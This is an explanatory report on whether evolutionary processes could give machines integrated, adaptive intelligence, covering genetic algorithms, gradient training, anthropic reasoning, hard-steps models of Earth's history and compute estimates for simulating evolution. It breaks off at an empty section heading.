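# Could evolution give machines the adaptive integration that humans have?

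## What evolution is and what adaptive integration means

Evolution is the change in a population over generations when its members differ, pass their differences on, and leave unequal numbers of descendants. On Earth it produced human beings, who can find their way through a strange town, remember which street was closed, and work out another route while talking to a passenger. Computer scientists began to run simplified versions of the process in the 1950s, mostly to solve engineering problems. Whether such a process could also give a machine something like the human ability to cope with these situations is an open question. It is difficult partly because people use "evolution" for several different procedures, and "intelligence" for several abilities that don't always occur together.

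### Variation, heredity and selection

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, named three conditions for evolution. Individuals in a population differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (selection), and parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do so too (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution.

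The list is deliberately short and doesn't include DNA or any particular mechanism of inheritance. It doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, its share of the population rises, and Lewontin counts that as natural selection. The things that evolve don't have to be alive. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules, with occasional mistakes. When the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The three conditions don't rule out computer programs either.

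*An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) works through an example small enough to check by hand. It starts with four strings of eight bits, labelled A to D, and scores each by the number of ones it contains. A string's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score, so on average B, which scores twice the mean, fills two of the four parent places, and C fills a third of one. In Mitchell's run, the draw paired B with D and B with C. B and D swapped all their bits after the first, while B and C were copied unchanged. Then a few bits flipped at random.

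| Generation | String | Ones | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 00000110 | 2 | random |
| 1 | B: 11101110 | 6 | random |
| 1 | C: 00100000 | 1 | random |
| 1 | D: 00110100 | 3 | random |
| 2 | 10110000 | 3 | start of B, tail of D, one bit flipped |
| 2 | 01101110 | 5 | start of D, tail of B |
| 2 | 00100000 | 1 | copy of C |
| 2 | 01101110 | 5 | copy of B, one bit flipped |

The average rose from 3 to 3.5, although the population lost its best string. All of the gain came from selection. The parents in the draw averaged 4 ones, swapping tails leaves the total unchanged, and both mutations happened to turn a one into a zero. (Two mutations in one generation is a teaching convenience. At Mitchell's rate of one flip per thousand bits, a population this small would see one about every thirty generations.)

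The population needs mutation to reach eight ones, because all four of the original strings end in zero and swapping cannot put a one in the last place. Selection can only favour variants that already exist, so it cannot favour strings ending in one until a mutation flips a final bit. At the same mutation rate, that takes about 250 generations on average.

### Fitness functions, natural selection and gradient training

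In this example, a person decided that ones are good. A score that people write to decide which variants leave copies is called a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) compares selection with a fitness function to horse breeding, where the breeder picks the parents with a trait in mind. In natural selection, variants spread because they survive and copy themselves, without a breeder or a score set by anyone. This can also happen in a computer if programs copy themselves and compete for a limited resource.

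The two processes differ in who chooses and also in whether fitness depends on the rest of the population. The string 11101110 scores 6 whatever the other three strings look like. A real organism's fitness, as Mitchell points out, depends on the other organisms around it, so the standard changes as the population changes. If foxes get faster, a slow rabbit is worse off. People can write a fitness function that makes variants compete against each other, which restores some of this dependence, but they still choose how the variants compete.

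Gradient training, the main way in which developers make today's AI models, needs no population at all. It starts from one neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input into an output, and from a measure of error, the loss. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The computer then moves all the weights at once:

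new weights = old weights − α × slope of the loss

where α is a small step size, and repeats this many times. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes gradient methods as the typical choice for both training and fine-tuning language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers often train further to carry out tasks. There are no competing copies. The direction of each step comes out of a calculation, where Mitchell's mutations were blind guesses.

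Evolution and gradient descent are less different than they sound. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a single network under repeated mutation. Each mutation adds a small random number to every weight. If the loss falls, the change stays; if the loss rises by ΔU, the change stays only with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is. The paper proves that as the mutations shrink, the network's average path is exactly the path of gradient descent, even though the process never computes a gradient. The step size is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

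Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and writes natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms in one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the traits or weights, f for the slope of performance, b for biases such as momentum, and ξ for noise. M rescales the step. In natural selection, M is the covariance of traits in the population, which is roughly how much the population varies in each direction. In plain gradient descent, M is a constant. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so we cannot use it to determine which procedure would produce a mind, or how quickly.

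The proof by Whitelam and colleagues covers only a single network of fixed structure. They note that schemes that mutate the network's structure, or evolve populations of communicating networks, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. Those are the schemes that look most like biology. A population can hold several different designs at once, and a mutation can add a new part, whereas a gradient exists only for weights the network already has.

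Evolution strategies, which some researchers now use to fine-tune language models, fall between evolution and gradient training. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes a version in which the computer makes randomly perturbed copies, or offspring, of a parent model, sometimes as few as 30. It scores each one, then adds up the perturbations, weighted by score, into a single change to the parent. No offspring survive into the next round. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports that in a small image classifier and two language models trained on number puzzles, the offspring performed worse than their parent for nearly all of training, yet the parent kept improving. A population in which worse offspring replaced their parents would decline. Here the offspring serve only to estimate which direction of change raises the score, so for most purposes the method belongs with gradient training,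 despite its name.

### Adaptive integration

The RNA population in Lewontin's example coped with a new chemical only because the slow copiers became rarer. No individual molecule coped with it, whereas an individual human can deal with a new difficulty within one lifetime, sometimes within a minute.

In this report, adaptive integration means one agent's ability to use perception, memory, learning, goals and action together in situations that nobody prepared it for. This is a working definition, and there is no agreed test for it. "One agent" excludes a lineage that adapts because its less suited members die, and "together" excludes a device whose camera and memory don't affect what it does. The condition about unprepared situations is the least precise. No situation is wholly new, so the ability comes in degrees, and an observer who knows little about a system's history will tend to overestimate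 how new a situation is to it.

*The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, a short essay by a founder of evolutionary psychology (Tooby, 2015), gives one reason to expect adaptive integration from evolution. Tooby described the mind as a bundle of specialised programs, each clever only in its own domain. Combining them is hard because something has to determine which program runs when, translate between programs that store information differently, and settle conflicts. Tooby's example was being stuck halfway up a cliff, where the terror of falling pulls against the need to reach safety. He argued that evolution solved these problems because natural selection worked on neural programs as "integrated bundles", and kept them to the extent that they regulated behaviour in ways that produced descendants. Sight, for example, is useful to an animal only if it guides what the animal does.

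Biologists and philosophers call anything that faces selection in this way an interactor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains the term, which is the philosopher David Hull's, as an entity that meets its environment "as a cohesive whole" and so causes some replicators, such as genes, to leave more copies than others.

Tooby offered an argument, but no experiment, for why selection would favour integration once some exists and is beneficial. The argument does not show that selection will find integration, and the RNA molecules never evolved it. It depends on whether whole behaviour or separate parts are scored, not on whether changes come from mutation or calculus, so gradient training that scores an agent's whole behaviour would put its parts under similar pressure. The breadth of today's language models counts against a strong reading of the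 "iron law", the claim that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists.

Tooby also rejected the idea that intelligence simply appears when transistor counts get high enough, and this point is harder to fault. Processing power, performance on one task and the capacity to handle new situations can each rise without the others. They often rise together because more computing allows more training, so people confuse them.

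Engineers measure a computer's work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and its speed in FLOP per second. A finished neural network can give the same answers in a tenth of the time on a machine with ten times the FLOP per second, but the extra speed does not add to what the network has learned.

In the bit-string example, only performance on one task improves. The population's scores rise towards the maximum of eight, but the computer running it stays the same, and a string of eight ones has no other use.

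A robot problem from *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) can illustrate the capacity to handle new situations. The robot must get from the entrance of a maze to the exit in at most 100 moves, and each candidate solution is a fixed list of moves. A genetic algorithm might find a perfect list, but that list would fail if someone moved a wall across the route. Suppose an engineer replaces the list with a touch sensor and one rule, which is to keep the wall on the right. The rule needs very little computation, and the robot may take longer in the old maze, so its score there can fall. But it will get through any maze whose entrance and exit are both on the outer wall. The robot is still far from adaptive integration because it has no memory and cannot learn.

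### Open-ended evolution

The bit strings cannot improve any further once they reach 11111111, but life on Earth has been evolving for about four billion years and shows no clear sign of stopping. Evolution is open-ended when, like life on Earth, it keeps producing new and useful forms without settling into a final state. This definition is workable, though researchers do not agree on it or on any other.

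*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes how participants at a workshop in York divided open-ended evolution into continuing adaptive novelty and continuing growth of complexity, each with subtypes. These categories overlapped badly, so Packard and colleagues proposed four others: interesting new entities and interactions; improvements in the capacity to evolve; major transitions, in which things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces; and shifts in meaning, as when the keywords that describe an industry take on new meanings. They reported that they still did not agree among themselves on the best way to categorise open-ended evolution.

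They conceded that the word "interesting" is vague and subjective, but they could not drop it. One contributor had built a very simple system that endlessly generates new entities, all statistically much the same, so endless novelty is easy to produce if any difference counts.

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, find that researchers still disagree about whether continual novelty is enough for open-ended evolution or whether complexity must also be able to grow without a fixed limit. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to a recent definition based on output that is both novel and learnable to an observer, because an agent could produce such output forever without getting better at anything. They propose measuring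 the least information about an environment that an agent would need to earn a given average reward. The environment is open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. This is impossible with a finite set of options. For instance, eight bits of information are enough to pick out any of the 256 eight-bit strings. Their definition applies to a learner in an environment, though, and extending it to an evolving population would take further work.

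An experimenter can check whether new and useful forms were still appearing when a run ended and how the rate had changed, but no finite experiment can prove that novelty would never stop.

Continuing novelty also doesn't guarantee adaptive integration. Microbes have evolved into about a trillion species, according to an estimate cited by Packard and colleagues, but none has a brain.

### Four questions for every case

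Experiments called evolution differ so much that they are hard to compare by their results alone. Four questions help with the comparison, and the bit strings illustrate how to use these questions.

1. What varied, and what did the copies inherit? In Mitchell's example, eight bits. The length of the string and the rule for copying it could not change.
2. What did the selecting, and for how long? A count of ones, for one generation. Mitchell gives 50 to 500 generations or more as typical for a genetic algorithm, which is very little by biological standards.
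3. Did novelty continue, and did one agent come to use several capacities together? Novelty has to end within 256 strings, and no string perceives or does anything.
4. How much did people supply? Nearly everything: the encoding, the population size, the ways of varying and the goal. Chance supplied the rest.

The fourth question is easy to neglect when a result is impressive, but it matters because variation and selection did not have to produce whatever people put in at the start. A search that begins with a language model trained on human writing starts with much that human evolution and culture had already produced, so its success is weaker evidence about what evolution could do from scratch.

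## Human intelligence as evidence that evolution can do it

Evolution produced humans without anyone giving it an encoding, a goal or human writing to learn from. Several philosophers and engineers have concluded that machines can reach the same level of ability, and some say this will happen soon.

The four questions have unusually good answers for life on Earth. Genomes varied in content, length and organisation. Natural selection has acted for about four billion years, though on animals with nervous systems for less than one billion. New forms kept appearing, and some individuals came to have adaptive integration, without people supplying anything. The evidence is limited because there has been only one run, and everyone who studies it is one of its products.

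### From flying animals to thinking machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the case in 1976 with a comparison to flight. Birds, bats and insects were flying long before anyone built an aeroplane, so engineers could be sure that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Moravec thought that intelligent animals should give them the same confidence about intelligence, and he expected success "in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put the case as two premises and a conclusion:

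1. Evolution produced human intelligence, by mechanical and non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. So people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

The first premise is about as well established as anything in biology. It shows that a physical process without foresight can produce a human mind, but a digital computer might still be unable to have one, because brains may work in ways that programs don't capture.

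The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which combines a claim about how hard the problem is with a claim about how capable engineers are, and gives a rough date for the result. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) analyzed this premise in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed people in virtually every domain of interest. This is a higher bar than adaptive integration, which a crow may have to some degree.

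They found two different arguments. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.

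The argument is that if evolution's blind search found a working design, then working designs can't be too rare or too well hidden, and engineers searching with foresight should find one too, without having to copy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom grant the fourth premise but see a risk of circularity in the third. A reader who accepts the third premise must already have some confidence in engineers, and that confidence has to come from something other than the history of life. A reader with enough confidence doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since good engineers might solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

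The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and adds that people will soon have computers fast enough to run genetic algorithms with as much cumulative "optimization power" as natural selection applied in our past. If so, people could evolve human-level intelligence themselves. This version does not depend on optimism about human cleverness, but it requires more computing power than Shulman and Bostrom expected from another century of Moore's law (the steady growth in what a computer can do for its price), unless engineers could make the search far more efficient.

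Chalmers also presented his argument in talks, including one in New York in 2009 that left the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thoroughly unimpressed. One of Pigliucci's complaints was that Chalmers expected simulated evolution in a virtual environment to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and so blurred the differences between natural selection, artificial selection, physical evolution and virtual evolution. Pigliucci had a point, because the evidence comes from natural selection in a physical world, while the forecast concerns selection by a fitness function in a simulated one.

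Separating the two arguments answers about half of this complaint. The complaint does not affect the argument from problem difficulty, because engineers may use any method they like, so the kind of evolution involved no longer matters. It still applies to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which depends on optimisation power being a single quantity that natural selection and a fitness function can both supply. Nobody has shown that it is, and a fitness function, unlike a natural environment, contains only what its writers thought to put in.

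Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could have an advantage over natural selection. Natural selection didn't favour intelligence in particular, and much of it acted on other traits, such as those that immune systems and parasites evolved in response to each other. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, with tests that get harder in small steps. That is plausible, but it depends on people knowing which tests lead to general intelligence.

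### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Both arguments rely on the premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom use two imaginary situations to show why we can't support that premise by pointing out that evolution succeeded.

In the Non-hard Intelligence scenario, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

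Whether evolution produces intelligence often or rarely, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it, because planets where evolution failed have no one to observe the failure. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Similarly, someone who asks runners at a marathon's finish line whether they finished will always hear yes, however many dropped out.

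The effect also weakens a more careful argument for a smooth path. In a 2004 book, Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived on Earth, far too few to have found human beings by trying genomes at random. That would be decisive if the search had happened only on Earth, but Shulman and Bostrom note that Baum left out the other planets. In a large enough universe, even extremely unlikely events happen somewhere, and we would be living where this one happened.

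### God's Coin Toss

How much our existence should count as evidence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. The people know the set-up but can't see each other. One of them discovers that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

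Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. Suppose that class is everyone God created. If the coin landed heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 10 in 1,000 are. The coin was fair, so heads and tails get weights of 1 and 1/100, and for an observer in the first ten rooms the chance of heads is 1/(1 + 1/100) = 100/101, or about 99%.

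Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one's own existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Before she sees her room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Her low room number then favours heads by the same factor, so she ends with even odds.

| Assumption | What she knows | Weight on heads | Weight on tails | Chance of heads |
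|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | the set-up | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| SSA | her room is one of the first ten | 1 | 1/100 | 100/101 |
| SIA | the set-up | 1 | 100 | 1/101 |
| SIA | her room is one of the first ten | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies if we replace the coin with the difficulty of evolving intelligence. SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because 10^1000 times as many planets would produce observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

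There are limits on how easily intelligence could evolve. If it evolved quickly and reliably, most civilisations would appear on planets younger than ours. SIA may therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, where evolution typically needs several billion years and often succeeds. Even then, the selection effect would barely weaken the evolutionary argument.

However, SIA has strange consequences elsewhere. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. SIA also gives us some reason to think that we live in a computer simulation, because simulated observers could greatly outnumber the rest. And if no fossil could plausibly change the conclusion about how hard intelligence is to evolve, then that conclusion depends very little on the history of life.

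SSA gives the opposite result. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether it was hard or not. The weights are equal, so our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis. SSA has its own weakness, because its answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the woman in the coin toss counts only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, SSA gives her even odds too.

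SSA does indicate where to look for better evidence about intelligence, namely in what evolved outside the lineage that led to humans. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which humans didn't need in order to exist. Suppose it is equally likely, at the start, that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. The discovery that Earth has bats then favours the second possibility by 100 to 1, by the same arithmetic as in the coin toss.

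### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Evolution also produced intelligent behaviour outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, with more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. They remember, use tools and communicate by sight. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. According to Shulman and Bostrom, elephants use tools, have a sense of number and pass the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection.

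Complex learning and tool use evolved independently in several lineages, including those of humans and octopuses. Biologists call this convergent evolution. Humans would find that human intelligence had evolved however unlikely it was, but this selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence, because humans could have existed without it. The fact that these abilities evolved several times on Earth suggests that the step to them from a worm's nervous system isn't extremely improbable.

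The most useful evidence on adaptive integration from natural history may be a crow called Betty, whom Shulman and Bostrom mention. She bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube, which nobody had trained her to do. She had to see the problem, keep the goal in mind and shape an object to fit. She is only one bird, and she was no doubt familiar with sticks, but she combined several capacities within one lifetime to solve a new problem.

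There is good reason for caution, because animals that behave alike may have different kinds of brain, and some of those designs may be dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom compare such designs to chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that don't transfer easily to anything else. An octopus's brain could likewise be impossible to extend to human level. If so, the ease with which it evolved would provide little evidence about AI that matches people, but it would still be evidence that evolution can produce a more modest form of integration.

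The lineages also weren't fully independent. They all inherited nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once. They may have shared less visible features too. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some shared regulatory genes, including PAX6, that the common ancestor already had. The lineages' common ancestor, a worm, could have carried some equally obscure feature that made intelligence possible later. That feature could have required extraordinary luck, and convergence can't rule this out because all the lineages inherited it.

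No other animal has reached human-level intelligence independently of us. This is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because a species with technology tends to take over the position that a second one would need. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, raise the possibility that humanlike intelligence evolved several times among our relatives and that our ancestors drove the others to extinction, perhaps including the Neanderthals. They also cite comparative research that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. For instance, wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes follow another's gaze. But the step from a precursor to a full human ability such as language may still have been difficult.

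### Locks and hard steps

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that our appearance so late in Earth's habitable period suggests that intelligence is rare.

Carter compared the time that evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers with the time a planet stays habitable. There is no obvious reason for the two to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. If evolution typically needed much less time, we should probably find ourselves on a young planet. If it typically needed much more, observers would evolve on only a few planets, by unlikely chance and often near the end of the habitable period. We live on an old planet, so Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far longer than a planet stays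 habitable.

Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a step on the way to intelligence as hard when it is "against the odds within the allowed time", meaning that its expected waiting time exceeds the period for which the planet stays habitable. The hard steps cannot be identified by how long they took.

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that the hard steps and the time left over at the end should all have similarly distributed durations. Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration, in which someone has to pick five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The person has one hour to open all five, and we only hear about the attempts that succeed.

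In Hanson's example of a successful run, the locks took roughly 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours to open. The first two times clearly belong to the easy locks. The other three are similar, although one of those locks normally takes a hundred times as long as another. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in successful runs, because any run in which it took longer than an hour would fail.

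The mathematics is short. Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time. Its chance of happening within time t is then about λt. For n hard steps that must come in a fixed order, the chance of completing all of them by time t is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

where n! accounts for the order. To find the chance that a planet finished by time t, given that it finished at some point within its habitable window T, we divide this by the same expression with T in place of t. Everything except the times cancels:

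chance of finishing by t, given success within T = (t/T)ⁿ

The λs no longer appear in the formula, so its result is the same whether the steps are hard or nearly impossible. We can therefore learn something about the number of hard steps from the date of our arrival, but almost nothing about how hard each one was.

With t = 4.5 billion years, T = 5.6 billion years and seven steps, the answer is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 22%. Shulman and Bostrom report 21% from Hanson's model, which is what the formula gives for a window of 5.5 billion years with the same 1.1 billion left. Seven hard steps are therefore compatible with our date, though planets that succeed would usually take longer than ours did. The same calculation for other numbers shows where the model starts to fail:

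| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion |

The leftover time also gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps. In the model, n hard steps divide the window into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, including the gap after the last step. If that final gap is 1.1 billion years out of 5.6 billion, there were about four hard steps, although an estimate from a single gap is very noisy.

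This rules out one important version of Hard Intelligence, in which evolution depended on lucky accidents the whole way. There could have been a handful of such accidents, but not hundreds. Between those accidents, ordinary evolution had to be good enough to produce the progress we see.

The model also limits how many hard steps could have come recently. If there were seven and the last one produced us, the other six would be scattered at random over 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees would be about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that this period contains at most one hard step.

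But even one hard step is a problem, because its odds could be 1 in 10^1000 without changing the dates we see. The implications for machines depend on which step it was. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts that Carter originally suggested two candidates: the origin of the genetic code and the "final breakthrough in cerebral development". If the genetic code was the hard step, AI developers can ignore it, since computers already copy information reliably. If it was the final breakthrough, evolution could produce crows on a million planets without ever producing people.

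Human-level intelligence could also be hard to evolve in a way that we couldn't detect from the dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but whichever design comes first blocks the rest, and most designs can't develop into human-level brains. Evolution would then get stuck early on most planets, but it would follow a normal timetable on the few where a good design came first. Shulman and Bostrom mention this possibility in a footnote and add that engineers could run into similar dead ends, although people are better than evolution at abandoning a bad approach.

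### Did evolution have to wait for oxygen?

Carter assumed that nothing else could have delayed our evolution. Mills and colleagues, in a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, think this assumption was his mistake. Earth scientists can name several other possible causes of delay, and oxygen is the best studied.

Judging by the highest settlements on Earth, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. By this reckoning, we arrived less than a third of the way into a window of about 1.4 billion years, rather than late in a window of 5.6 billion. Complex cells and animals also need oxygen, though much less of it, so they probably had to wait too. There may therefore have been no hard steps, because each innovation could have come fairly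 soon after conditions allowed it.

Supporters of hard steps usually point to innovations that seem to have happened only once, such as the origin of complex cells. Mills and colleagues reply that an event can look unique without being improbable. The first lineage to succeed may have filled the available space and shut out later ones, or other lineages may have succeeded too but died out without a trace. They cite the amoeba *Paulinella*, whose ancestors acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 90 to 140 million years ago. Plants and algae got theirs through a separate event more than a billion years ago, which biologists had widely treated as unique. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know about them.

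Mills and colleagues claim only to have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it. Telescopes may help test it by showing how common oxygen-rich atmospheres are on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Such atmospheres should be common if there are no hard steps, and rare if the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis was one.

Hanson replied on his blog. His *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025, grants that any one of the great transitions might have waited for the environment. But he thinks that Mills and colleagues leave two facts unexplained. The transitions are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time that life has left. The hard-steps model predicts both, while without it they would be a "remarkable coincidence". He adds that we see no signs of other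 civilisations, so something on the path from dead matter to a visible civilisation must be extremely unlikely. (Most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, according to Mills and colleagues, because they have searched so little of the sky.)

The argument from even spacing is weaker than it looks. The model predicts that the gaps have the same average length, but the gaps in any one history can still be very unequal. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps, from the origin of life to the origin of our species, with four gaps between them that average 0.84 billion years. If chance alone divided those roughly 3.4 billion years into four gaps, the shortest would average about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.75 billion. The actual shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion, so Earth's history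 is, if anything, more regular than the model predicts. Four gaps are too few to prove much either way, and some of the regularity may come from the choice of candidates, since proponents use even spacing as one test of whether a step was hard.

Hanson's reply is more persuasive where it allows that both explanations could be partly right. He notes that if some of the time was spent waiting for the environment, the hard-steps model still applies to the rest. If waiting took up three of the 4.5 billion years, the formula becomes (1.5/2.6)ⁿ, and the chance of finishing this early is down to 19% with three hard steps. So if Mills and colleagues are even partly right, the dates allow fewer hard steps, but still more than zero.

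The disagreement continues. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) judges that the criticism has reduced the impact of Hanson's later model of expanding alien civilisations. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), however, still treats our late arrival as evidence that life seldom develops into intelligence, though only weak evidence, which seems right. It suggests that this conclusion may hold whether one defines intelligence narrowly or broadly.

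If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence would be a likely result of evolution under suitable conditions, which supports the evolutionary argument. But those conditions would matter a great deal. Although engineers who evolve programs don't have to wait for oxygen, they do have to provide an environment in which intelligence is an advantage. On Earth, organisms made much of that environment themselves, including the oxygen.

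### A possibility without a date

Variation and selection can produce adaptive integration, since they have done so in people and, to a lesser degree, in several other lineages. The observation selection effect doesn't weaken this conclusion, which requires only one success. We know less about how reliably the process works. Convergent evolution makes it unlikely that getting from the first simple nervous systems to animals like crows was extremely difficult, unless the common ancestor of the convergent lineages was itself very lucky. There is much less evidence about the difficulty of getting from crow-like intelligence to human intelligence. The evolutionary dates are consistent with a hard step there, and they don't limit how hard it could have been.

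None of this supports the claim that machine intelligence will arrive "before long". That timing depends on confidence in engineers in the argument from problem difficulty, and on expectations about computers in the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Even "non-hard" describes only how often intelligence evolves on planets with life. Evolution could produce it on every such planet and still need billions of years and an entire biosphere each time.

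## The cost of rerunning evolution on computers

A computer could in principle run an evolving population much faster than nature does, so engineers might not have to wait billions of years, but they would need an enormous amount of computation. Published guesses range from about 10^36 to 10^60 operations. The range is so wide mostly because people disagree about how much of natural history engineers would need to copy.

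### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom began by leaving out most of life. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the molecules that supply a cell with energy, although natural selection may have spent much of its power on them. They counted only the time since the first nervous systems, which is less than a billion years. (Eric Baum has argued that some relevant developments came earlier, because the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable representation for an evolutionary search.)

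Shulman and Bostrom also counted neurons instead of animals. Testing the variants usually takes most of the computing in an evolutionary algorithm, and a test of intelligence probably means letting a simulated brain develop, learn and think. There are about 10^19 insects. A honeybee has just under a million neurons and a fruit fly has 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

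The computing power needed to simulate one neuron depends on how much detail the model includes. We multiply that figure by 10^25 neurons, and then by 10^9 to fit a billion years into one year of running time, to get the speed the computer needs. Multiplying that speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10^7, gives the total computation in the last column.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second for the whole run | Total FLOP |
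|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neurons in groups | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic, with many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The top of that range agrees with the table, but the bottom is a thousand times too low. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, but the least demanding model they describe takes one operation per second.

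The 10^31 figure appears to be a slip, judging by their own comparison with Moore's law. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply 10^16 by 10^15, giving 10^31. They concluded that a century would not close the gap, which is barely true if the range starts at 10^31 and clearly true if it starts at 10^34.

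### The evolution anchor

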